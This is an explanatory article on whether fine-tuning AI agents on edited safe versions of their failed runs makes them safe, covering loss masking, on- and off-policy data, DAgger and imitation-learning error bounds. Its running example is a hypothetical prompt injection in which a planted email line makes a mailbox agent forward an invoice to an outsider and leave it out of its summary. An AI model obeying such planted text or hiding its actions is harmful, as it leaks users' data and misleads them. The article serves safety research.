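# Whether Rewritten Demonstrations Make Agents Safe When They Act on Their Own

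## Rewritten trajectories and the agent's own rollouts

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads a task, writes out some reasoning, calls a tool such as a browser or a mail client, reads the result, and repeats this until it gives a final answer. Developers can change how an agent behaves by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. When an agent does something unsafe, the unsafe run is an easy source of examples. An editor changes the run so that the agent does the right thing, and the developer trains the agent to imitate this edited version, called a *rewritten demonstration*. The editor can be a person, a stronger model, or the same model with better instructions.

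Automatic checkers can often flag a bad run, but Yin, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* that these checkers usually do not supply the run that should have happened. Editing the bad run does supply it. The worry is that the agent never produced the edited run, and may rarely or never reach the situations in it when it acts alone.

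### An email agent and its edited run

A user asks a hypothetical agent with access to their mailbox to go through the morning's messages and list what needs a reply. The agent lists the inbox, which holds three messages, and opens the first two. The second looks like a supplier's question about a delivery, but further down somebody has planted an instruction telling AI assistants that handle this mailbox to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The agent forwards the invoice, and the mail server returns "message forwarded". The agent then opens the third message and writes a summary that doesn't mention the invoice.

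Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection, and it happens outside laboratories. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at human readers and AI assistants at once.

An editor then replaces the forwarding call in the record of the run. In the new version, the agent notes that the line came from a stranger's message and not from the user, does not act on it, and opens the third message. The editor also adds a warning to the final summary.

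The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing its next output given everything in its context. Here, the policy is the language model. A *trajectory* is the full record of one episode, from the task through the reasoning, tool calls and tool results to the final answer. The *prefix* of a step is the part of the trajectory before it. A *rollout* is a trajectory that the agent generates by acting freely, so each step follows from the agent's own earlier steps. The original mailbox run is a rollout, but the edited version is only a trajectory because no agent generated it by acting freely.

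In the notation of Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, $x$ is the task, $a_t$ is everything the agent writes at turn $t$ (reasoning and tool call together), and $o_t$ is the result the environment returns. The prefix at turn $t$ is then

$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

and the agent draws $a_t$ from its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$. In the mailbox run the forwarding call is $a_4$, and $s_4$ ends with the text of the second message, planted line included.

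### What the training loss covers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given target outputs. On expert trajectories it also goes by the name of behavior cloning. Write the whole trajectory as one sequence of tokens $z_1, z_2, \dots$ (the word pieces a model reads and writes), and let $m_i$ be 1 if token $i$ belongs to one of the agent's turns and 0 if it came from the user, the system prompt or a tool. The loss is

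$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \sum_i m_i \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i}) \Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which trains a tool-using agent on 30,395 demonstrations, uses a loss of this form: tool results stay in the context but drop out of the sum.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, explains why the mask is needed. A model trained on tool results learns to invent them instead of calling the tool, and the problem doesn't show on the dashboard because the loss still falls smoothly. An unmasked loss would even train the mailbox agent to write planted instructions.

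The mask limits what the model learns to write, but the model still reads the masked text. *ACC* (2026) notes that a masked tool result affects the weights only indirectly, through the agent's later tokens, so the agent can learn about the planted line only from the steps that follow it. The loss also gives the corrected step no special weight. In the edited run, most of the terms it sums are for listing an inbox and opening messages, which the agent already did properly.

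### Who wrote the prefix, and who wrote the action

*On-policy data* comes from the current version of the model in training, and *off-policy data* comes from any other source, such as a human, another model, an editor or an older version of the model. These labels don't separate who produced the prefix of a training example from who produced the action that the model learns to imitate after it. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, draws a similar distinction between the "state source" and the "signal source" and complains that the names of algorithms hide it. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, classify training as on-policy by the source of the prefix alone. The mailbox example shows why both sources matter.

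Suppose a stronger model, the *teacher*, does the whole job, and the weaker agent, the *student*, trains on the record. The teacher checks the senders' addresses and opens only the two messages from people the user knows. Every prefix and every action in the record is the teacher's. The student sees a good example of handling mail, but it may see no example of what to do just after reading a planted instruction.

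An editor could instead keep the agent's first three turns exactly as they happened and replace only $a_4$. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) builds a safety dataset from pairs like this, each joining an agent's own prefix to an edited target action. Each prefix contains only the history and tool results up to that point, and each target must be safe and executable and must end the harmful task. The method applies no correction where the model already stops safely on its own.

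The prefix stops matching the agent once the editor's step enters the record, though. Every later prefix contains text the agent did not write, so the closing summary follows an off-policy prefix even if the agent wrote the whole summary. Training also weakens the match, because after enough updates the agent may open the messages in a different order, and $s_4$ would then come from an older version of the agent.

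Developers can also generate training data with a hidden safety prompt. The developer adds a line to the system prompt, such as one telling the agent never to act on instructions inside emails, records what the agent does, deletes the line, and trains on the rest. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this method at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, with Claude models in scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. The data is off-policy even though the model wrote it, because the model with the hidden line is a different policy from the one the developer deploys. Over several turns, the prefixes, meaning the earlier steps that each new action follows, also come from the steered policy.

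Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, worked out what the difference amounts to for single replies to harmful requests. They put an instruction to refuse in front of the request, sample from a frozen copy of the model, keep the replies that a safety classifier accepts, and train on those without the instruction. Let $p$ be the frozen model's distribution over replies, $\alpha$ the share of its unprompted replies that the classifier accepts, and $p^+$ the distribution of those accepted replies. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. For any distribution $r$ made up of accepted replies,

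$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+).$$

The term $-\log \alpha$ is the distance that safe targets cannot avoid. If the model replies safely one time in twenty, it is about 3.0 in natural logarithms. The remaining term is extra distance, and it is zero only when the training data match the model's own unprompted safe replies. A hidden instruction makes safe replies more frequent, but it can also change *which* safe replies the model gives, which makes the extra term positive. Lee and colleagues bound this term by how unevenly the instruction reweights the safe replies. Sampling without the instruction keeps the extra term at zero but yields few safe examples when $\alpha$ is small.

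Hidden instructions can also leave traces in the text. In *EvoIn*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled trajectories under temporary instructions and tools, then trained the model to work without them. A model trained on the raw trajectories cited a mandatory "step 0" that no longer existed to justify its actions, and called a tool it no longer had. On unfamiliar benchmarks it ran out of turns in 19.4% of cases, compared with 6.1% for a model trained on trajectories edited to remove such references. These were document-reading tasks, not safety tests, but a safety prompt could leak in the same way ("as instructed, I will ignore commands in emails").

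Yin and colleagues, by contrast, leave the extra text in. Their agent sees its own failed trajectory with a checker's feedback and proposes repairs. Their SFT loss, as written, keeps that repair prompt as the context for the repaired run. The agent's own policy produces the repair, but the agent will not see the repair prompt when it opens a new mailbox.

The last case is the free rollout, in which the agent produces every prefix and every action, and nothing is edited or hidden. It is the only one of these cases that resembles deployment. A rollout contains no better action to copy, so it can improve the agent only if somebody adds a judgment, such as a score for the episode or a teacher's assessment of each token.

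### Running the episode again after an edit

Replacing one step makes the rest of the record false. If the editor replaces the forwarding call with "open the third message" and changes nothing else, the next line is still "message forwarded", a result the new call never produced. The mask does not help, because the false result stays in the context and the agent's later steps respond to it. The model would learn to treat a forwarding confirmation as an ordinary reply to opening a message, or to summarize a third message it never read.

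A careful pipeline executes the edited run again. *FullStack-Agent* (2026), which adapts trajectories for web programming, resets the project to its starting state, replays the edited actions in order, and replaces the inspection tools' old results with the new ones. *TACO* (2026) reruns every block of code in its training data and discards trajectories whose recorded results disagree with the real ones, on the grounds that they would teach the model to hallucinate observations. Yin and colleagues likewise reset the environment before executing and scoring a repair. All of this requires an environment that can be reset, such as a sandboxed mailbox rather than a live one with real correspondents.

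Some pipelines produce training trajectories without running them in the environment. *SynthAgent* (2025) edits web trajectories offline, so it makes only conservative changes, such as deleting redundant steps or swapping two that do not affect each other. Replacing an unsafe call with a safe one is a bigger change than any of those. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses a language model to write the entire trajectory, including tool results, and then checks that the calls refer to tools that exist. Such data can be internally consistent, but the tool results are a model's predictions of what the environment would have returned.

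### Four training methods in one table

Li and colleagues write the main training methods as one objective. At each round the developer collects prefixes $s$ from some source $p_s$, takes target actions $a$ from some source $p_a$, gives each pair a weight $w$, and updates the weights to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a(\cdot \mid s)} \big[\, w(s,a) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big],$$

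leaving aside an optional penalty for moving too far. During the update the prefixes, targets and weights count as fixed data. In the table, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_e$ the teacher.

| Method | Source of prefixes | Source of targets | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher's trajectories | Teacher | 1 |
| DAgger | Episodes in which student and teacher share the turns | Teacher | 1 |
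| On-policy distillation | Student's rollouts | Student | $\log \pi_e(a \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ |
| On-policy reinforcement learning (RL) | Student's rollouts | Student | Advantage: how far the action's score beats the average |

In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the student acts, the teacher provides the action it would have taken in each situation the student reaches, and the student is trained on those actions. This is meant to cover the prefixes that follow the student's own early mistakes, where errors otherwise compound.

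The entry for on-policy distillation differs from the usual description, also used in Nie's own table, in which the teacher is the source of the targets. Both descriptions fit, because the student samples a token and the teacher's probability for that token determines whether training makes it more or less likely. Suppose the mailbox agent gives the forwarding call a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.001. The weight is then $\log(0.001/0.6)$, about −6.4, so training strongly reduces the call's probability. Zhao and colleagues show that if the student instead matches the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens at the same prefix, using the opposite direction of KL divergence, the method becomes a form of DAgger.

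SFT on a rewritten demonstration belongs in the top row, except that the prefixes are the agent's own up to the first edit. The editor supplies the targets, and every weight is 1. Training therefore makes the safe step more likely after $s_4$, and the forwarding call becomes less likely there only because the probabilities have to sum to one. On-policy distillation and RL can put a negative weight on the forwarding call itself, wherever the current agent makes it. But they can reinforce a good step only after the agent takes it, whereas an editor can write in a safe step that the agent would almost never have produced.

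### What would count as a yes

The question is whether an agent trained on rewritten demonstrations behaves safely in its own rollouts, over many steps, when nobody is editing them. Yin and colleagues' tests show roughly what is needed to answer it. They run the agent on tasks held out from training. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material an agent reads, they count how often the attack succeeds, how often the agent still finishes the user's task, and how often it refuses too broadly. The last two counts matter because an agent that refuses to open email will never forward an invoice, whether the request came from an attacker or the user.

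To show that rewritten demonstrations make agents safe, an experiment would have to find that they cause a clear drop in unsafe actions on held-out tasks, while the agent still gets the user's work done. The drop would also have to be as large late in a long episode as near its start. Yin and colleagues' full method adds an RL stage and collects fresh failures each round, so its overall score cannot show on its own that the demonstrations caused the improvement. A low loss on the edited trajectories would not be enough either, because the mailbox agent can give the safe step a probability near one after the editor's prefix and still forward the invoice when it opens the messages in a different order.

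## How imitation errors compound and what DAgger changes

A mailbox agent that has learned the safe step after one prefix can still fail after another. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system, often a robot or a game player, to copy an expert's recorded decisions, worked out how much this can hurt performance well before language agents existed. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test inputs come from the same source as training inputs. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that a learner that acts breaks this assumption, because its decisions affect what it sees next. The resulting difference between the prefixes in training and those the agent meets when it acts is called *covariate shift*.

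*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes the problem in a racing game. A person drives a kart, and a program learns to predict the person's steering angle from the screen image. The program does about as well on held-out images as on its training images, so it isn't overfitting. It still fails three or four times a lap, and more data does not fix this. Sooner or later it steers slightly wrong and the kart drifts toward the edge. The screen then shows a view that the person almost never encountered, so the program is more likely to steer badly again.

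### From one slip to a quadratic bound

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner's action at step $t$ differs from the expert's in the states the *expert* reaches, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps. A developer can estimate $\varepsilon$ from held-out demonstrations.

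Now imagine the learner and the expert $\pi_e$ doing the same task side by side, with the same luck. They see the same states until they first disagree, so the first disagreement happens in a state that the expert reaches. The chance that it has happened by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. After that, the learner may be in states it never trained on, and a low error on the demonstrations promises nothing about its behavior there. At worst it pays 1 at every remaining step while the expert pays nothing. Adding up the steps gives

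$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_e) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \varepsilon_i \;\le\; T \cdot T\varepsilon \;=\; T^2 \varepsilon.$$

If a learner has the same chance of a slip, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, at each of $T = 50$ steps, it avoids all slips with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$, so the chance of at least one is about 39.5%. If it never recovers, it stays off course from its first slip onward, for an average of $\sum_{t=1}^{50} (1 - 0.99^t) \approx 10.9$ steps. If it recovers at the next step, each slip puts it off course for only one step, and the average is $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ steps.

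| Steps $T$ | Chance of at least one slip | Steps off course, recovery at the next step | Steps off course, no recovery | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 5 | 401.7 | 2,500 |

If the agent never recovers from a slip, lengthening an episode from 10 steps to 50 multiplies the loss by about 20. The growth slows once most episodes contain a slip, since an agent can't be off course for more steps than the episode has. Beyond 100 steps, the bound exceeds the number of steps in the episode, so it gives the developer no information about the loss.

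At 50 steps the bound is more than twice the 10.9 in the example, but a learner with the same average error can lose 25. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a small problem called CLIFF, in which one wrong action drops the learner into a state it can never leave. Suppose the learner takes that action half the time at the first step and copies the expert perfectly at the other 49. Its average error is still 0.01, but it loses $0.5 \times 50 = 25$ steps on average. A mailbox agent that did 49 routine steps exactly as the expert would, but obeyed the planted instruction half the time at the remaining step, would also have an average error of 1%.

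A second mistake can sometimes cancel the first. *Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Vodrahalli (2017), describes a game with two buttons, 0 and 1. After the first round, the correct button depends on the number in a picture and the previous correct answer. If that answer was 0, the correct button is the number in the picture, and if it was 1, the correct button is the other number. The learner knows this rule but uses its own last press as the previous answer. After one wrong press, it applies the rule correctly but keeps getting wrong answers until another mistake puts it back on track. The expert never makes a mistake, so the demonstrations don't show how to recover from one.

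Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a formula, due to Kääriäinen, for the expected number of mistakes in a setting like this:

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$ it comes to about 9.4 mistakes. The held-out error would have suggested 0.5.

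### The DAgger loop

The obvious remedy is to train the learner in the states it will reach itself. Forward training, one of Ross and Bagnell's two algorithms from 2010, does this one step at a time. It trains a policy for step 1, lets that policy take step 1, asks the expert what to do at step 2, trains a separate policy for step 2, and so on. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of input it will get in use. But a 500-step task needs 500 policies, and they are of little use until the last one is trained.

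DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced a year later, trains a single policy over several rounds. In round $i$ it does the following:

1. Run episodes with the mixture policy $\beta_i \pi_e + (1-\beta_i)\pi_i$, which lets the expert choose the action with probability $\beta_i$ and the current learner $\pi_i$ choose it otherwise.
2. For every state visited in those episodes, record the action the expert would take there.
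3. Add these pairs of states and expert actions to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
4. Train the next policy, $\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole collection.

Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so round 1 is plain imitation of the expert's own episodes. After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy does best on validation episodes.

For the mailbox agent, round 1 would be a teacher's clean records of handling mail. In round 2 the agent works alone, opens the third message first, reaches the planted line by a route the teacher never took, and forwards the invoice. The teacher then supplies an action for every prefix in that episode, such as carrying on with the user's task when the prefix ends with the planted line, and telling the user what happened when it ends with "message forwarded". Round 3 starts from an agent trained on the data from both rounds. Keeping the round 1 pairs stops the agent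 from forgetting the ordinary mail handling it learned from them.

The expert's share $\beta_i$ matters early on, when a poor learner wastes its episodes. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. Mario tended to get stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never included getting free. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, Mario traveled 3,030 units on average when the expert's share halved each round, against 2,980 when the expert acted only in round 1. But the expert's share must eventually shrink toward zero, or the learner keeps training on states that it reaches only with help.

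### Why repeating the loop gives a guarantee

The proof uses an idea from online learning called *no regret*. In each round the current policy acts, and its loss is how often it disagrees with the expert in that round's states. After $N$ rounds, $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average loss that any single policy would have had over all the states so far. An algorithm has no regret if, as $N$ grows, the average loss of the policies it produced approaches $\varepsilon_N$ or falls below it. Retraining on the whole collection has this property when the loss function is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

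If the policies' average error over the rounds is near $\varepsilon_N$, at least one policy has an error no higher than that average. Once the expert chooses almost none of the actions, the states in a round are the ones its policy reaches alone, so that policy has a low error in its own states. Plain imitation does not guarantee this. When the cost is disagreement with the expert, the policy's expected total cost is about $T\varepsilon_N$ instead of the $T^2\varepsilon$ of plain imitation. Bagnell states the guarantee this way: either the collected examples become too hard for the learner to fit, or one of the policies matches the expert with roughly $T\varepsilon$ error over the whole task.

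$\varepsilon_N$ can be larger than the error rate on clean demonstrations, because it includes the messy states that the learner's own mistakes lead to, and one model has to fit all of them. The proof also requires a lot of interaction, since the number of rounds grows with $T^2$ when the number of episodes per round is fixed.

In practice, Ross and colleagues needed far fewer rounds. On the kart track they ran 20 rounds of one lap each, with about 1,000 labeled images per lap. The kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps because the expert's laps were nearly all alike.

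The DAgger paper's handwriting test is closer to how a language model works. The program reads a word one character at a time and uses its previous guess to help predict the next character. Ignoring the previous character gave 82% accuracy, training with the correct previous character gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain is modest, probably because only a small part of the program's input depends on its own output, but a language agent's own output can fill much of its context.

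### How much one mistake costs

DAgger's linear growth depends on what a mistake costs when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let $Q^{e}_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ to the end if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert does everything after that. The recoverability parameter $u$ is a number such that, for every action and every state the learner can reach,

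$$Q^{e}_t(s,a) - Q^{e}_t(s,\pi_e(s)) \le u.$$

To see how $u$ enters the bound, start with an episode that the expert handles entirely, then hand the steps to the learner one at a time from the beginning. Handing over step $t$ changes the total only if the learner disagrees with the expert there, and then by at most $u$. Ross and colleagues add up the $T$ changes and get

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_e) + uT\varepsilon,$$

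where $\varepsilon$ is now the learner's error in its *own* states. With an error of 0.01 over 50 steps, the extra cost is at most 0.5 if $u = 1$ and at most 2.5 if $u = 5$. If a mistake can spoil the whole episode, $u$ is 50 and the limit is 25, the same as for plain imitation.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) compares three small problems that differ only in how hard it is to return to the one good state. If the expert can return in one step, DAgger's loss grows like $T\varepsilon$. If returning takes $k$ steps, the loss grows like $kT\varepsilon$, and if returning is impossible, every method can lose on the order of $T^2\varepsilon$. Plain imitation can lose that much even in the easiest problem, because the expert never leaves the good state and so its demonstrations don't include the single action that would bring the learner back.

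Swamy and colleagues show that errors can still compound when the learner can ask the expert about any state it visits. If mistakes are unrecoverable, an error rate of $\kappa$ in a single state can lead to a loss on the order of $\kappa T^2$ over an episode of $T$ steps. To keep the loss linear in $T$, the learner's error rate has to shrink roughly as $1/T$.

### Leaked passwords and deleted databases

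Many of the agent actions that worry people are unrecoverable. If an agent posts a password on a public page, an expert who takes over can delete the post and change the password, but can't retrieve copies that strangers have already made. The expert can restore a deleted database, however, if there is a recent backup and they know where it is. Recoverability therefore depends on the expert and on what counts as a cost, as well as on the environment.

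A developer's choice of cost function can hide this. If every step from the leak onward adds a cost of 1, a leak at step 10 of 50 has a total cost of 41, $u$ is close to $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain imitation's. If the leak instead adds a cost of 1 once and nothing afterwards, $u$ is 1 and the bound for 50 steps is 0.5, which looks low. But this is a bound on the expected number of leaks per episode, and no bank would deploy an agent with that guarantee. If any slip could be the leak, keeping the chance of one below 1% requires an error rate of about 0.0002 per step over 50 steps, and about 0.00002 over 500.

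When the teacher gives advice matters more than how much it gives. After the mailbox agent has forwarded the invoice, the teacher can usefully show it how to admit the mistake and warn the user, but this can't undo the forwarding. Advice on the prefix that ends with the planted line can prevent the agent from forwarding the next invoice. DAgger collects this advice wherever the current agent encounters such a line, including after sequences of actions that appear in no demonstration. DAgger can therefore still lower the chance of the harmful act itself, although $u$ limits how good the guarantee can be.

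Plain DAgger has two drawbacks for this purpose. When the learner is in control, DAgger records the expert's action but executes the learner's, even if it is harmful. This is acceptable in a sandbox but not in a live mailbox. DAgger also ignores how harmful each action is, so opening two messages in an unusual order counts as a disagreement with the expert, just as forwarding the invoice does.

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, introduced an algorithm called AggreVaTe. It replaces the expert's preferred action with an estimate of the cost-to-go, which Bagnell describes roughly as how hard it would be for the teacher to recover from the learner's mistake. Training can then concentrate on the few steps where a wrong action does lasting damage. AggreVaTe needs more computation and data, because somebody has to estimate what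 would follow from actions the expert would never take.

Where the learner practices also matters. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) tests a method that steers practice toward states that are close to the expert's and from which the learner can still recover. A version that sought only unfamiliar states learned well early on but ended up worse, most clearly on a simulated walking task and a maze. In these control problems, physics determines whether the learner can recover. For an agent with a mail client, the comparable states would be those just before an irreversible tool call.

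### Which assumptions fit a language agent

The central assumption fits agents well because an agent's outputs become part of its next input, both directly, as text in the context, and indirectly, through the tool results they cause. Spencer and colleagues describe how the direct route goes wrong in a self-driving car that receives its own previous action as input. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the car learns that braking predicts more braking, and after one mistaken touch of the brake it can stay stopped. Similarly, an agent that has obeyed one instruction from a stranger's email has a record of doing so in its context, and could treat it as a precedent for obeying others.

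A language agent's state is its whole prefix, as in the notation of Li and colleagues, so a mistake stays in the state unless something trims the context. The agent therefore can't return to one of the expert's states, as a kart can when it steers back to the middle of the track and sees the usual view again. To recover, a language agent has to behave well despite an unusual history.

The derivation assumes that the learner may do anything after its first mistake, which is probably too pessimistic. A language model is pretrained on a vast amount of text, so a prefix that is new to the fine-tuning data may still resemble something it was trained on. Counting every difference from the expert as an error is also too strict, since two differently worded summaries can be equally good. Moreover, SFT minimizes log loss rather than this count, and later theory gives a better bound for log loss than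 $T^2\varepsilon$.

Even in robotics, imitation usually does better than the worst case. Spencer and colleagues trained plain imitation on 25 expert trajectories for each of several standard simulated tasks and found it close to the expert on most of them. On a walking task it scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496. When they also gave the learner its own previous action as an input, the average fell to 4,451, though scores varied widely between runs. They argue that these benchmarks are easy because the learner can represent the expert's policy, so enough data can drive the error toward zero. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot copy the expert everywhere. These learners cannot avoid some mistakes and need to interact with the environment. A small student of a much larger teacher may well be one of them.

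The loss also depends on how well the expert's demonstrations cover the states the learner visits. Spencer and colleagues show that if the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, plain imitation loses at most $TCu\varepsilon$. With $C = 10$, $u = 1$ and the usual values for the rest, that bound is 5 steps instead of 25. The teacher who opens only mail from known senders never reaches the planted line, so no finite $C$ exists for the states that contain it. Rewritten demonstrations that keep the agent's own prefix do cover those states.

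The no-regret proof carries over less well because it requires a strongly convex loss, and the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights. Bagnell notes that the formal results cover simpler models, such as linear predictors, but that DAgger often works well with more complex ones. It is also unclear how to measure the length $T$, since an agent's episode might contain 50 turns and 20,000 tokens. Bagnell suggests reading $T$ as how long one mistake can go on causing others. A misspelled word in a summary might cause no further mistakes, while a false belief about who the user is could cause them for the whole episode.

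Training once on rewritten demonstrations resembles a single round of DAgger in which the expert corrects only the steps that went wrong. But DAgger's guarantee depends on running the newly trained agent and correcting it again. An agent that has just learned to ignore one planted instruction will open messages it used to skip, and a developer who stops after one round has no expert actions for the steps it takes after opening them.

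## When fixed demonstrations are enough in theory

DAgger needs an expert in every round of training, and a developer who already has a set of edited runs would rather train on them once and stop. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives conditions under which SFT, with its log loss, does as well as DAgger using only fixed demonstrations. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly and must use the same weights at every step, and the total reward of an episode must stay within a fixed range. Under these conditions, the number of demonstrations the learner needs doesn't grow with the length of the episode, and querying the expert during training cannot improve on this in general.

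This is consistent with the quadratic bound $T^2\varepsilon$ because the two results hold different things fixed. The quadratic bound limits the damage that a given error per step can do. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations and limit the error that can remain after training. A 500-step demonstration gives the learner ten times as many steps to match as a 50-step one, so a learner that fits it should have a smaller error per step.

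### Counting the policies that fit

The argument is simplest when every policy always takes the same action after the same prefix. The *policy class* $\Pi$ is the set of policies that training could produce. *Realizability* means that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy. If it does, at least one policy in $\Pi$ fits every demonstration perfectly, so training can discard any policy that doesn't.

Take a candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction $q$ of episodes. It fits one demonstration with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent demonstrations with probability $(1-q)^n \le e^{-qn}$. The chance that any candidate this bad survives is at most $|\Pi|e^{-qn}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates. If the developer accepts a failure chance of $\delta$, every surviving candidate has

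$$q \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidates, $\delta = 0.01$ and 2,000 demonstrations, $q$ is at most 0.92%. The length $T$ appears nowhere in the formula.

This limits how often the learner would disagree with the expert in the *expert's* episodes, but the developer cares about the learner's own. As in the quadratic bound, the two kinds of episode unfold the same way until the first disagreement, so a disagreement is equally likely in both. If the learner never disagrees, it earns what the expert earns. Otherwise it loses at most $R$, the largest possible total reward, so its expected loss is at most $Rq$.

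A language model assigns probabilities to actions, which calls for a more general version of the argument. The probability of a whole trajectory $z$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$P^\pi(z) = P(x)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The probabilities of the task and the tool results are the same for every policy. Minimizing the log loss on the actions therefore picks the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most likely. Standard theory for such maximum-likelihood estimates bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectories:

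$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_z \big(\sqrt{P(z)} - \sqrt{Q(z)}\big)^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no trajectory in common. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues show that the expected loss is at most $4R$ times this distance. Nobody can put a useful number on $\log|\Pi|$ for a large language model, so developers can use the theorem to see how the need for data scales, but not to calculate how many runs to edit.

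Language models use the same weights at every step. This matters because a learner with a separate policy for each step has a far larger policy class, and $\log|\Pi|$ then grows in proportion to $T$. Forward training produces such a learner, and DAgger keeps its theoretical advantage in that case.

Foster and colleagues gave the learner the expert's architecture with fresh random weights, which guarantees realizability, and varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps. As episodes got longer, the gap in reward between learner and expert stayed roughly flat on a simulated walking task and fell slightly in the Atari game BeamRider. Held-out log loss also tracked reward closely on the walking task, so a developer there could judge the learner by its loss on demonstrations. But when a small transformer had to close a string of brackets in the right order, the gap in reward grew with length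 even though the weights were shared. Longer strings need a more complicated expert, and the policy class has to grow to contain it. Long agent tasks may well be more like the bracket task than the walking task, since a late step can depend on something the agent read at the start.

### Why querying the expert may add nothing

Foster and colleagues built a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies to show that online methods can't do better in general. One mistake lowers the total reward by at most 1, the case that suits DAgger. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, any method still loses at least on the order of $T/n$, whether or not it queries the expert. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) calls this surprising, given earlier results in favor of DAgger and related methods.

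The same paper constructs exceptions to this general result. In one two-step problem, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but its second action can repair any mistake made at the first step. DAgger can skip learning the first action and learn the repair, which never appears in the offline demonstrations. In another problem, a state that the expert never visits would reveal which candidate is the expert. A learner that deliberately visits that state needs only a handful of episodes, but DAgger gains nothing because it doesn't explore deliberately.

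The theory also fits language agents better than it fits many robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can compound exponentially when actions are continuous, even if the demonstrations are infinitely long. A learner can reproduce a tool call exactly, which it can rarely do with a continuous action such as a steering angle.

### Safe or unsafe, once per episode

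Suppose an episode scores 1 if the agent does nothing unsafe and 0 otherwise. Then $R = 1$, and in the deterministic case the agent's chance of an unsafe episode exceeds the expert's by at most $q$. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.01$, about 1,840 demonstrations bring $q$ down to 1%, whether episodes last 50 steps or 500. This also protects the user's work, because an agent that never departs from the expert finishes whatever the expert finishes.

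A language model that samples its outputs is not deterministic, and the guarantee for such experts is usually weaker. The loss can shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times the data. But the size of the $1/\sqrt{n}$ term depends on how much the expert's score varies from episode to episode. An expert that is safe in every episode always scores 1, however much its wording changes, so this term disappears. If the expert is unsafe in 1% of episodes, the variance in the formula is at most 0.0099. A reliably safe expert therefore gives the agent a better policy to copy and reduces the number of examples needed to copy it.

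### When the expert is outside the class

Without realizability, the learner can at best find the closest policy in its class. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study how much worse an algorithm's choice can be. If the closest policy is at squared Hellinger distance $d$ from the expert, an algorithm with unlimited data ends up at a squared distance of at most $C \cdot d$. They ask whether $C$ grows with $T$.

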